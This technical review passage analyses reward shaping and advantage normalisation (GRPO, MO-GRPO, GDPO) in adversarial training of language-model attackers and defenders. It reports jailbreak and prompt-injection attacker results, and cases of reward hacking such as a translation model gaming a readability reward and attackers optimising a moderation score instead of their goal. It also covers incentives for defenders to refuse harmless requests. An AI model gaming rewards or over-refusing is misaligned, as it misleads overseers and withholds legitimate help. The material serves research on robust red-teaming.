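With several players, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so the multi-agent version of the single-agent result is about Nash equilibria, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others'. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, however many players receive it. When the other players' policies are fixed, shaping changes a player's total reward by −Φ(s₀) whatever that player does, so its best replies stay the same, and therefore so do the equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, added that any other form of bonus may change the equilibria in some game.

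Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two learners in a coordination game. The first player chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. In the risky branch, the players gain 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. Without shaping, the learners reached the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero. In the latter case, the players settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium of the original game, rather than learning to mismatch.

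With an ordinary bonus, however, the players learned to mismatch. They received 30 for reaching the mismatch, plus smaller bonuses for the states leading to it. The 30 outweighed the loss of 10 and created an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

Lu and colleagues define a matrix game as a game with a single state in which each player chooses once. In such a game, as with whole texts, a potential that depends only on the state adds only a constant, so the theorem does not cover a bonus for a particular action. Matching pennies is a standard matrix game, and it is simple enough to show exactly what such a bonus does.

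Suppose an attacker chooses between two tactics while a defender chooses which one to guard against, and neither sees the other's choice. The attacker receives +1 if the defender guards against the wrong tactic and −1 if it guards against the right one. The defender receives the opposite. Now pay the attacker a bonus b for using tactic 1, whether or not it works. If the defender guards against tactic 1 with probability q, the attacker can expect

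- from tactic 1: (1 − q) − q + b = 1 − 2q + b
- from tactic 2: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

While both tactics remain in use, the attacker must expect the same from each, since otherwise it would do better to use only one. Setting the two expressions equal gives

q = 1/2 + b/4

The attacker's mix must likewise leave the defender indifferent between its two options. The bonus does not affect the defender's payoff, so the attacker still plays each option half the time and still wins half the time. Subtracting the bonus from the defender's payoff, to keep the game zero-sum, would not change this, because the defender's choice does not affect whether the attacker receives the bonus.

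| Bonus b | Attacker uses tactic 1 | Defender guards against tactic 1 | Attacker wins | Attacker's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 97.5% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 2.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.1 |

Below b = 2, the bonus changes the defender's behaviour but does not make the attacker use tactic 1 more often. This is harmful if the purpose of training is a robust defender. At b = 1, an outside attacker that always used tactic 2 would win 75% of the time, compared with 50% against a defender trained without the bonus. The win rate during training stays at 50%, so it does not reveal the weakness.

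When b is above 2, tactic 1 gives the attacker more reward than tactic 2 even if the defender always guards against it. The attacker loses the contest but receives b − 1 in total, which is more than the 1 it would get from a certain win with tactic 2. It therefore always uses tactic 1, so it is completely predictable and never wins. Its total reward is b/2 below the threshold and b − 1 above it. Both equal 1 at b = 2, so the total does not drop there.

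The sharp threshold depends on these particular payoffs and on both players reaching equilibrium, which may not happen in real training. Red-team defenders also read the attack before they answer, so matching pennies is a reasonable model only if guarding against one tactic leaves the defender weaker against another. The bonus must also favour one tactic, which a format bonus earned by every attack does not.

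Paying the bonus only when tactic 1 succeeds removes the threshold. The attacker's expected reward from tactic 1 becomes (1 − q)(1 + b) − q, and the defender's equilibrium probability becomes

q = (2 + b) / (4 + b)

which stays below 1 however large b is. The attacker keeps using both tactics equally and wins half the time. The defender still guards too heavily against tactic 1, but less so than before: at b = 1, it does so 60% of the time instead of 75%.

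## How one reward comes to dominate the training updates

An auxiliary reward can dominate training without changing which policy is best. This happened to Wang's household agents, whose prediction bonus was too small to make failing more rewarding than succeeding. The bonus dominated because the calculation that turns rewards into training updates can give a tiny reward as much weight as a large one.

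### From rewards to advantages

Many projects train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. For each prompt, the algorithm

1. samples a group of G outputs from the current policy,
2. adds up each output's weighted rewards to get a single total, r,
3. subtracts the group's mean total, and
4. divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread.

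The advantage of output i is therefore

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁶, that prevents division by zero. Every token in the output receives this advantage. Using the group's mean as the point of comparison saves the cost of training a second model to predict the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has a purpose. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as an adaptive step size, which makes larger updates on prompts where the rewards vary little. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the success gets an advantage of about 10, compared with about 1 without the division.

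Suppose an attacker writes four attacks for the same prompt and all of them fail. The reward is 1 for success plus a weight times a style score.

| Style score | Reward at weight 0.1 | Advantage | Reward at weight 0.001 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | −1.34 | 0.0002 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.45 | 0.0004 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.0006 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.34 | 0.0008 | 1.34 |

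The weight multiplies both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. With ε at 10⁻⁶, a designer would have to cut the weight below five millionths to halve these advantages.

The weight works as intended when the group contains a success. If the attack with the lowest style score had succeeded, the rewards at weight 0.1 would be 1.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and the advantages 1.73, −0.63, −0.58 and −0.53. The advantages of the failed attacks would then differ by at most 0.1, compared with 2.7 when every attack fails. But the average squared advantage is 1 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread. A group whose attacks differ only in style therefore contributes to the update on the same scale as one that contains a success.

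### Why games produce one-sided groups

With a single yes-or-no reward, a group of four failures has no effect, because every advantage is zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) makes the same point about a group in which every answer is correct. Adding a style reward to either kind of group produces an update whose direction depends only on style.

Adversarial games produce groups in which every attack has the same outcome when one side nearly always wins. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, all G attacks in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 5%, all attacks fail in 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of 16. At a success rate of 95%, all attacks succeed in the same shares of groups.

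An auxiliary reward can dominate the updates even when the attacker's success rate over the whole run is 50%. If the attacker always succeeds on half of its goals and always fails on the other half, no group of attempts at the same goal contains both a success and a failure. The problem also tends to affect both players together. When a defender resists every attack, all its answers earn the same safety reward, so a bonus for format or length determines which answers become more probable.

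Wang traced the collapse of the household agents to groups in which every attempt failed. The largest advantages in these groups were always between about 7 and 9, across bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. They could exceed 1.34 because the software normalised up to 200 steps together, and a larger pool allows more extreme values. The updates favoured predictable situations, so the agents kept to familiar places and completed fewer tasks. This produced more all-fail groups, which strengthened the effect. In one run where Wang tracked the share of all-fail groups, it reached 100% as the success rate reached zero.

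Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. With the bonus, these agents completed 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. Removing both the division and the bonus gave 52.6%, so the bonus had become harmless but still did not help. When Wang kept the division and discarded the all-fail groups, which removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, agents completed 39.6% of tasks. An agent that had already collapsed when the division was removed stayed at zero for all 11 later checkpoints.

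Most of these scores come from single runs, and Wang's agents had no opponent. But the cancellation follows from simple algebra and requires only that the primary reward be equal across the group.

Dominance by one reward is not always harmful. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model on 30 competition mathematics problems without reference answers. An answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer in its group and −1 otherwise. Among the matching answers, a bonus of at most 0.05 favoured reasoning whose uncertainty changed smoothly from one part to the next but varied widely overall. The bonus could not lift a minority answer above a majority one, but Gwak and Ritter note that its weight approximately cancels when all the answers agree. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was still 2.08 percentage points higher than without the bonus.

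When every attack has failed, using a secondary preference to choose between them trains the attacker to produce failed attacks that better satisfy that preference. Choosing this way may do little harm when all the candidates are correct answers.

### When one reward varies more than another

A reward can also dominate groups in which the primary reward is not saturated, simply because it varies more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how strongly each reward correlates with the final advantage. For large groups, the correlation for reward k is

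(σ_k² + X_k) / (σ · σ_k)

where σ_k is that reward's standard deviation, σ the standard deviation of the total, and X_k the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. If the rewards are unrelated, X_k is zero and the correlation is just σ_k/σ.

In one of their simulations, two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the rewards' correlations with it are 0.20 and 0.98. Their influence is therefore unequal even when both have a weight of 1. The variant Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, but this does not equalize their influence because it changes the size of the advantages in a group and leaves their proportions the same.

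High variance also doesn't mean that a reward is informative. Ichihara and colleagues built a test with 50 options and three rewards. The rewards had the same underlying average, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward tended to fall when the first rose. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues trained translation models with one reward for accuracy, the primary objective, measured by BLEURT, and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. During training, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score. GRPO training raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote the English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language-model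 judge preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time.

### Normalising each reward separately

Reward-decoupled normalisation scales each reward by its own statistics before combining them. MO-GRPO, the method of Ichihara and colleagues, applies GRPO's formula to each reward R_k and adds up the results:

A = Σ_k (R_k − mean(R_k)) / std(R_k)

With K unrelated rewards and large groups, each reward now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards. Changing a reward's units has no effect.

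In the translation experiment, the Llama model trained this way scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability, and the judge preferred it to the starting model 68.8% of the time. For translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO and 14.7% for the starting model.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried to repair the Chinese readability score by adding a large penalty for text in another language. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate against the starting model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO reached 74.0% with the same penalty. Most of GRPO's disadvantage therefore disappeared once the readability score no longer had such an obvious flaw. In another test, scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation from an older dataset also prevented the hacking. This suggests that the rewards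 need sensible relative scales, but that these don't have to be calculated from each group. A fixed scale would also avoid magnifying tiny reward differences in groups where every output fails, although Ichihara and colleagues warn that it can make learning unstable when the data change.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, introduces a similar method based on a different objection to GRPO. Suppose each prompt has two outputs, and each output is scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If the outputs' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. It gives the same advantages when the totals are 0 and 2, although the better output now satisfies both rewards instead of one. GDPO gives ±0.7071 in the first case and ±1.4142 in the second. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by G − 1, while the four-attack example divides by G.

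GDPO first calculates a separate advantage A_k for each reward within the group. It then multiplies these by their weights and rescales the sum across the whole training batch, which contains many groups:

A = Σ_k w_k A_k

Â = (A − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + ε)

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the objection to continuous scores for image captions, including one for clarity and fluency. They prove that, with the other outputs fixed, an output's advantage in GRPO depends only on its total score, so different combinations of scores with the same total get the same advantage.

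Whether this is a defect depends on what the designer intended, since a weighted sum already treats outputs with equal totals as equally good. GDPO makes the rewards' relative weights vary between groups, because a point of any reward counts for more where that reward varies less. It also doesn't recover every distinction lost in the sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example in which three outputs score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1. Each reward produces nonzero advantages on its own, but with equal weights they cancel exactly, and GDPO makes no update either.

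### How well GDPO works

The first test was tool calling, in which a model must choose a function and fill in its parameters. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded correct calls on a scale from −3 to 3 and correct format with 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO.

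They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change that had worked for Wang's agents. This time the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. This may be because the correctness reward has a much larger scale, so the format reward matters very little unless something amplifies it. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies it in groups where all the calls are equally correct, so the same effect that harmed the household agents may have helped these models learn the format.

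In mathematics, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult competition, with a limit of 32,000 tokens during testing.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After GRPO | After GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
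| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO in every row of the table, but both left all three models less accurate on AIME than before training, though accuracy rose on some easier benchmarks. The training curves for the smallest model show that it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under either method, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO. Separate normalisation did not give correctness priority, but the table includes no run without the length reward, so it cannot show how much of the accuracy loss that reward caused.

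Lowering the length reward's weight did not reliably fix this. On the seven-billion-parameter model, reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The models clearly began to write longer answers only at 0.25. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that a model may optimize for the easier reward first even when that reward has a lower weight.

In programming, when the rewards were for passing tests and for keeping correct programs short, GDPO raised the average share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four benchmarks. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO produced shorter answers and fewer errors.

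Other groups have had mixed results. *LightningRL* (2026) rewarded both accuracy and speed, and found that separate normalisation greatly reduced the share of output pairs with nearly identical advantages. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on either of two rewards alone harmed the other, while GDPO improved both, and improved faithfulness to the prompt more than rewarding faithfulness alone did. But *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained programming models of four sizes with seven rewards and found GDPO about level with GRPO at three of the sizes. The difference was clear only at seven billion parameters, 48.9% against 47.3%. Verma also lists GDPO as a per-channel idea that failed.

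### The four failed attacks under GDPO

GDPO gives each of the four failed attacks a success advantage of zero. Their style advantages are still −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, but GDPO applies the weight of 0.1 after normalisation, which reduces them to −0.134, −0.045, 0.045 and 0.134. If the designer multiplied the style score by 0.1 before normalising it, the weight would cancel as before. The same happens in MO-GRPO, which applies no weights after normalisation.

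The batch-level scaling can undo some of this protection. It is meant to stop the advantages from growing as designers add rewards, and Liu, Dong and colleagues report that training sometimes failed to converge without it. But it divides the advantages by a standard deviation that depends on how many groups contain both successes and failures. The table gives the final advantage of the failed attack with the best style score, assuming that success and style are unrelated in the mixed groups.

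| Share of groups with both successes and failures | Final advantage for style |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.95 |
| 0% | 1.34 |

GDPO therefore keeps style from dominating as long as the primary reward still distinguishes between outputs in a reasonable fraction of the batch. If every attack in the batch fails, the weight cancels completely, as it did under GRPO. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without the batch step, for a model that turns music files into readable code. In that version, the style advantage would stay at 0.134 regardless of the other groups.

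In adversarial training, designers may want an auxiliary reward to guide the attacker while it is still losing. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used GDPO to train attackers and defenders in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their attacker earns one reward when the defender's answer achieves the harmful goal and another when its prompt is coherent, faithful to the goal and in line with the assigned strategy. They argue that the prompt reward provides a useful signal early on, when attacks rarely succeed. Batch-level scaling also amplifies the prompt reward most when attacks rarely succeed. This amplification will help if prompts with higher scores are closer to succeeding. Otherwise, it may teach the attacker to write well-formed prompts that do not work.

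### Equal influence is not priority

Normalising each reward separately can even rank a failure above a success. Suppose again that only the attack with the lowest style score succeeds. MO-GRPO gives it 1.73 for success and −1.34 for style, totalling 0.39. The failed attack with the highest style score gets −0.58 for success and 1.34 for style, totalling 0.76. Training therefore encourages that failed attack more than the only one that worked. An unweighted sum of the raw rewards would have ranked the successful attack first, at 1.2 against 0.8.

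The next table compares this group with the one in which all four attacks fail, and includes CorrGRPO, the alternative that Hu and colleagues propose. They note that the variance of a summed reward is the sum of the covariances between all its parts, so one reward with a large scale can determine the size of every advantage in the group. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91.1% of that sum. CorrGRPO still subtracts the mean from the ordinary weighted total, but divides by the square root of the summed correlations, which do not depend on scale.

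| Method | All fail: best style | One succeeds: the success | One succeeds: failure with best style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, style weight 0.1 | 1.34 | 1.73 | −0.53 |
| GRPO without division, style weight 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.72 | −0.22 |
| MO-GRPO | 1.34 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| GDPO, style weight 0.1, before batch scaling | 0.13 | 1.60 | −0.44 |
| CorrGRPO, style weight 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.07 | −0.33 |

In the all-fail group, style is the only reward that varies. Its correlation with itself is 1, so CorrGRPO divides by 1 and style's contribution stays small. However, CorrGRPO doesn't make rewards on different scales equally influential, so the designer still has to choose the weights well.

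Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is a poor fit when one objective matters more or one reward is less reliable, giving safety and style as an example. Their instruction-following experiment, which combined a reward model's quality score with a reward for staying close to a reference length, shows the problem. Starting from a Qwen model with a quality score of 5.55, GRPO raised quality to 5.81 but moved responses further from the reference length. MO-GRPO moved them slightly closer and left quality at 5.51. The researchers consider MO-GRPO's result the right one when two equally important rewards conflict, but if quality was the primary objective, training made no progress on it.

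Separate normalisation also amplifies errors in a grader's scores. Style scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 produce the same normalised advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, even if the differences are pure noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on the constant ε to stabilise rewards that hardly vary, but a value of 10⁻⁶ is far too small to help here. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for ordinary GRPO that a lower bound on the error in the update rises as the variance of the reward falls. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a learned model of human preferences. It made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

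Normalising a reward does not make it harder to game, and may give it more influence if it previously varied little. Wang also tested separate normalisation on the household agents, with the prediction bonus limited to its original weight. The agents no longer collapsed, but two runs completed only 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks in the final evaluation, compared with an average of 44.1% without the bonus. The largest advantages from the bonus were smaller than in the harmless runs without division, so their size alone does not explain the damage. Separate normalisation may have caused it by also shrinking the reward for success. Completing a task was originally worth 100 times the largest bonus, but giving both rewards the same spread and then weighting the bonus by 0.1 reduces the ratio to roughly ten to one.

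*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) normalises each reward separately and gives the primary reward explicit priority. The combined advantage keeps the sign of the primary advantage, so an output with a below-average primary reward cannot rank above one with an above-average primary reward. This would keep the successful attack ahead of the stylish failure. The guarantee has no effect when all four attacks fail, because none is above average on the primary reward.

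## Diversity, style and helpfulness rewards in red teaming

In red teaming, designers often reward attackers for variety and style, and defenders for helpfulness. Helpfulness is nearly always part of the defender's goal, while variety may be part of the attacker's goal or an extra, depending on how the team plans to use the attacks.

### OpenAI's four multiplied rewards

In 2024, Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker wrote five attacks in a row for the same goal, and each attack earned

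R = success × similarity to an example × diversity × length factor

Success was the grader's score for the defender's response. The similarity term applied only to the first attack and kept it close to an example written for that goal. Because the examples varied widely, this discouraged the attacker from using the same attack for every goal. The diversity term rewarded later attacks for differing from earlier ones.

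The length factor discouraged the attacker from exploiting the diversity term by adding arbitrary text to make an attack look new. Beutel and colleagues also valued short attacks because real users are more likely to come up with them. But they found that rewards close to zero hurt training, and they considered length less important than the other three qualities. They therefore limited the factor to between 0.5 and 1, so excess length could reduce an attack's reward by at most half.

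The table shows their results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attacks per goal, with the variation between three training runs. Both diversity columns measure the distance between the attacks' embeddings (numerical representations of their text), but the last column ignores differences in topic. The curiosity bonus, from earlier work by other researchers, penalises attacks that resemble those in previous batches.

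| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success and length only | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Goal-specific grading and similarity term | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| The same, plus diversity over several attacks | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
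| Full method, with diversity of style | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of training on success alone, but its attacks were seven times as diverse. Beutel and colleagues wanted attacks that were both varied and effective, so this is a trade-off rather than crowding out. When they counted only the best attack in each sequence, the attackers trained on several attacks in a row succeeded every time, as did the attacker trained on success alone. The diversity reward made the average attempt less likely to work, but every goal could still be achieved.

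The curiosity bonus comes closer to crowding out the primary objective. Its success rate averaged 0.69 but varied widely across runs. Two runs at 0.93 and one at 0.21 would give the same mean and spread. Success was high on the first attack in a sequence and then dropped. Beutel and colleagues also found the attacks fairly uniform when they read them, so the bonus added little real variety.

The untrained attacker has the highest diversity score but almost never succeeds, so the measure must count failed attacks. It doesn't show how many different failures each attacker found in the target model. The full method does best on style diversity partly because its reward measured the same thing.

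The diversity reward did not clearly reduce attack success on prompt injections. Success was 0.32 ± 0.10 without the reward, 0.42 ± 0.04 with it, and 0.35 ± 0.03 when it covered only style.

### Attackers that ignored their specific goal

The clearest displacement in the study happened within the success term. For jailbreaks, this term averaged a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of unsafe content, with a score from a language model that answered a yes-or-no question about the specific goal, such as whether the response gave the requested instructions. The success column in the table uses only the Moderation API score.

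The attackers did far worse when judged by the specific question. Success was 0 for the attacker trained on success alone and 0.01 for the one with the curiosity bonus, but neither had been rewarded for meeting the specific goal. The attackers that were rewarded for it reached only 0.15 when they wrote a single attack and 0.03 when they wrote several. Beutel and colleagues report that these attackers often ended up optimising for the moderation score and largely ignoring the goal.

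This was possible because the two scores were averaged. An attack that produced clearly unsafe content unrelated to its goal could score 1 on moderation and 0 on the goal, and still receive half the maximum reward. Beutel and colleagues mention that they could have multiplied the scores instead, which would have reduced that attack's reward to zero. But multiplying would also make almost every reward near zero early in training, when attacks rarely satisfy both graders.

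Whether this counts as crowding out depends on which score represents the primary objective. Beutel and colleagues relied on the specific goals to make the attacks cover different kinds of failure, so those goals were central to the design. If they are the primary objective, the general score displaced the goal it was supposed to accompany. The prompt-injection results support this reading, because the specific question was the only measure of success there and attackers satisfied it 32% to 42% of the time. However, the two tasks may differ in difficulty, so a jailbreak attacker trained on the specific question alone would be a better comparison.

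The drop from 0.15 to 0.03 may be a second case of an auxiliary reward crowding out the primary objective. It occurred when Beutel and colleagues added the diversity reward, but they lengthened the sequences at the same time, so the reward may not be the cause.

### A diversity term that sometimes caused collapse

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker to generalize to goals it had not seen in training. Their graded reward worked best when it gave −0.2 for a malformed output, 0 for a well-formed attack that failed and 1 for a success. The format penalty is unlikely to crowd out success, because an attack must be well-formed to succeed.

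With this reward, the best attacker's success rate on the training goals was 85%, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals, the rates were 29% and 21%, and an attacker trained against a different target reached 38% on those goals. The successful attacks were slightly less diverse than the untrained model's, but among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more diverse attacks.

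Padmakumar and colleagues then tried to restore the lost variety. They collected a reference set of attacks from the untrained model and paid the attacker for being unlike them, giving this term the same weight as the original reward. The results depended on the rest of the setup:

- An attacker trained for one pass through the data, against another copy of Qwen3-8B, lost a little success on the training goals. It gained success on new goals, and its successful attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's.
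- An attacker trained for three passes against Gemma 3 12B, the setup that had worked best without the diversity term, collapsed. Its success on the training goals became extremely low.

In the first case, the bonus supported the primary objective of generalising to new goals. In the second, it coincided with a near-total collapse in performance on that objective. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse and lacked the compute to try other reward weights.

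The design of the term suggests two possible causes. One is that it measured distance from a fixed set of old attacks, so an attacker could earn the full bonus by repeating a single output unlike those in the set. The other is the scale of the rewards. Padmakumar and colleagues give the reward for success as 1 in their main experiments but as 0.2 in their description of both diversity runs. If 0.2 is correct, lowering the average similarity by 0.2 would earn as much as turning a failed attack into a successful one. Neither cause explains why the first attacker improved under the same term.

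### Narrowing without a diversity reward

Leaving out the diversity reward also has a drawback. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender against each other three times, rewarding the attacker only for success. To track variety, Tava measured the average distance between attacks written for the same harmful request and divided it by the untrained attacker's average. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

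After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had variety scores of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Some of the loss of variety reflects longer attacks, since long texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gives scores of 0.68 to 0.72, still a substantial loss. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell.

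Here the reward for success displaced a quality that the designers had not rewarded, the reverse of an auxiliary reward crowding out the primary objective.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause of the attacker's loss of variety. One attacker trained against a learning defender, as before, and another against a fixed defender. After 12 updates, the first had kept 89.1% of its variety and the second 49.6%. The learning defender seems to have slowed the loss but did not prevent it.

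The records suggest that the narrowing builds up because a reward based only on success makes attacks similar to earlier successes more probable, so the next batch contains more of them. From the first update, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures. The size of the updates and a cap on the number of training examples explained little of the narrowing. But each condition had only one run, and Tava did not test whether changing the reward would stop the process.

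Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when the defender learns. Attackers trained against an improving copy of themselves produced attacks 21.8% more diverse than those of attackers facing a fixed defender. A defender that learns to block repeated attacks thus creates some pressure towards variety without an auxiliary reward that the attacker could exploit.

### Varied wording without varied attacks

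Bullwinkel and colleagues ran one of the better-controlled tests of a diversity bonus. They trained three attackers for 200 steps, varying only the treatment of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is. The first attacker had no entropy control. The second received a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, and this bonus grew when the attacker was losing. For the third, the algorithm kept entropy steady by rescaling the training updates instead of adding a bonus.

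| Entropy control | Final entropy | Attack success rate | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| Rescaled updates | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The diversity bonus lowered attack success by about ten points and raised measured diversity only slightly. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that most of the new variety was in the phrasing, and that the attacker still relied on a narrow set of strategies. If the primary objective is success, this fits the definition of crowding out, because the same training without the bonus did better. Even if the objective is variety, the bonus added little. The weight was also hard to set. With a maximum weight of 0.1, the attacker remained usable, but at 0.15 the bonus dominated the updates and the text became incoherent.

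A bonus for varied wording may also do little to help the defender. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing methods for training prompt-injection attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith, which encourages high entropy, was the model for the bonus that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. RL-Hammer's developers have studied rewards for attacks that differ in wording from one another. During training against a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, PISmith's attacks succeeded 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer's 33.39%.

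He and colleagues then trained the agent to resist the attacks each method had found, and tested it on three kinds of attack it had not seen. Under the strongest of these, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith's attack success rate had been twice as high. They attribute this partly to repetition, since both methods kept finding similar strategies and an attacker can satisfy either kind of diversity measure by rewording. When the purpose of red teaming is to produce a robust defender, attack success is itself only a proxy for that goal.

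Their alternative is to break attacks down into reusable components and give a bonus when a successful attack can't be explained by components already found. A failed attack gets no such bonus, however unusual, which removes one easy way for diversity to displace success. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, adaptive attacks succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against agents trained with the complete method. The method also changed how the agent was trained, so the diversity reward explains only part of this result.

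*CoFiBreak* (2026) also rewards variety in strategy rather than wording. It reports 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 98.8% of goals. This suggests that attacks can be both varied and successful when the reward measures a kind of variety that matters. However, the method uses a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot reward any that are not on the list.

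### Building usefulness into the defender's reward

For defenders, the usual auxiliary reward is for helping with harmless requests. *Self-RedTeam*, a zero-sum game by Liu and colleagues, provides this reward through its payoff for refusals.

*AdvGame*, the method of Paulus and colleagues, is not zero-sum, because making the defender produce nonsense hurts the defender without helping the attacker. The defender is rewarded for complying with harmless requests and for deflecting harmful ones with safe, related information.

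The two methods also differ in how they keep attacks faithful to the original request. Liu and colleagues give a bonus for faithfulness, while Paulus and colleagues never let an unfaithful attack win a comparison against a faithful one. The bonus is an auxiliary reward meant to keep the contest meaningful, but the reward for winning sometimes outweighed it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker kept a high success rate but preserved the intent of only about half the requests. An attacker that made every prompt harmful would get the same faithfulness score, since half the original requests were harmless.

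The payoffs in Self-RedTeam also show why a defender might refuse harmless requests even though each such refusal costs it reward. Let a be the amount at stake for a harmless or harmful response, and b the amount at stake for refusing or answering the right kind of prompt. Suppose the defender sees a prompt that has a probability h of being harmful, and that answering a harmful prompt always produces a harmful response. Its average rewards are

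- for refusing: a + (2h − 1)b
- for answering: (1 − 2h)(a + b)

Answering is better only when

h < b / (a + 2b)

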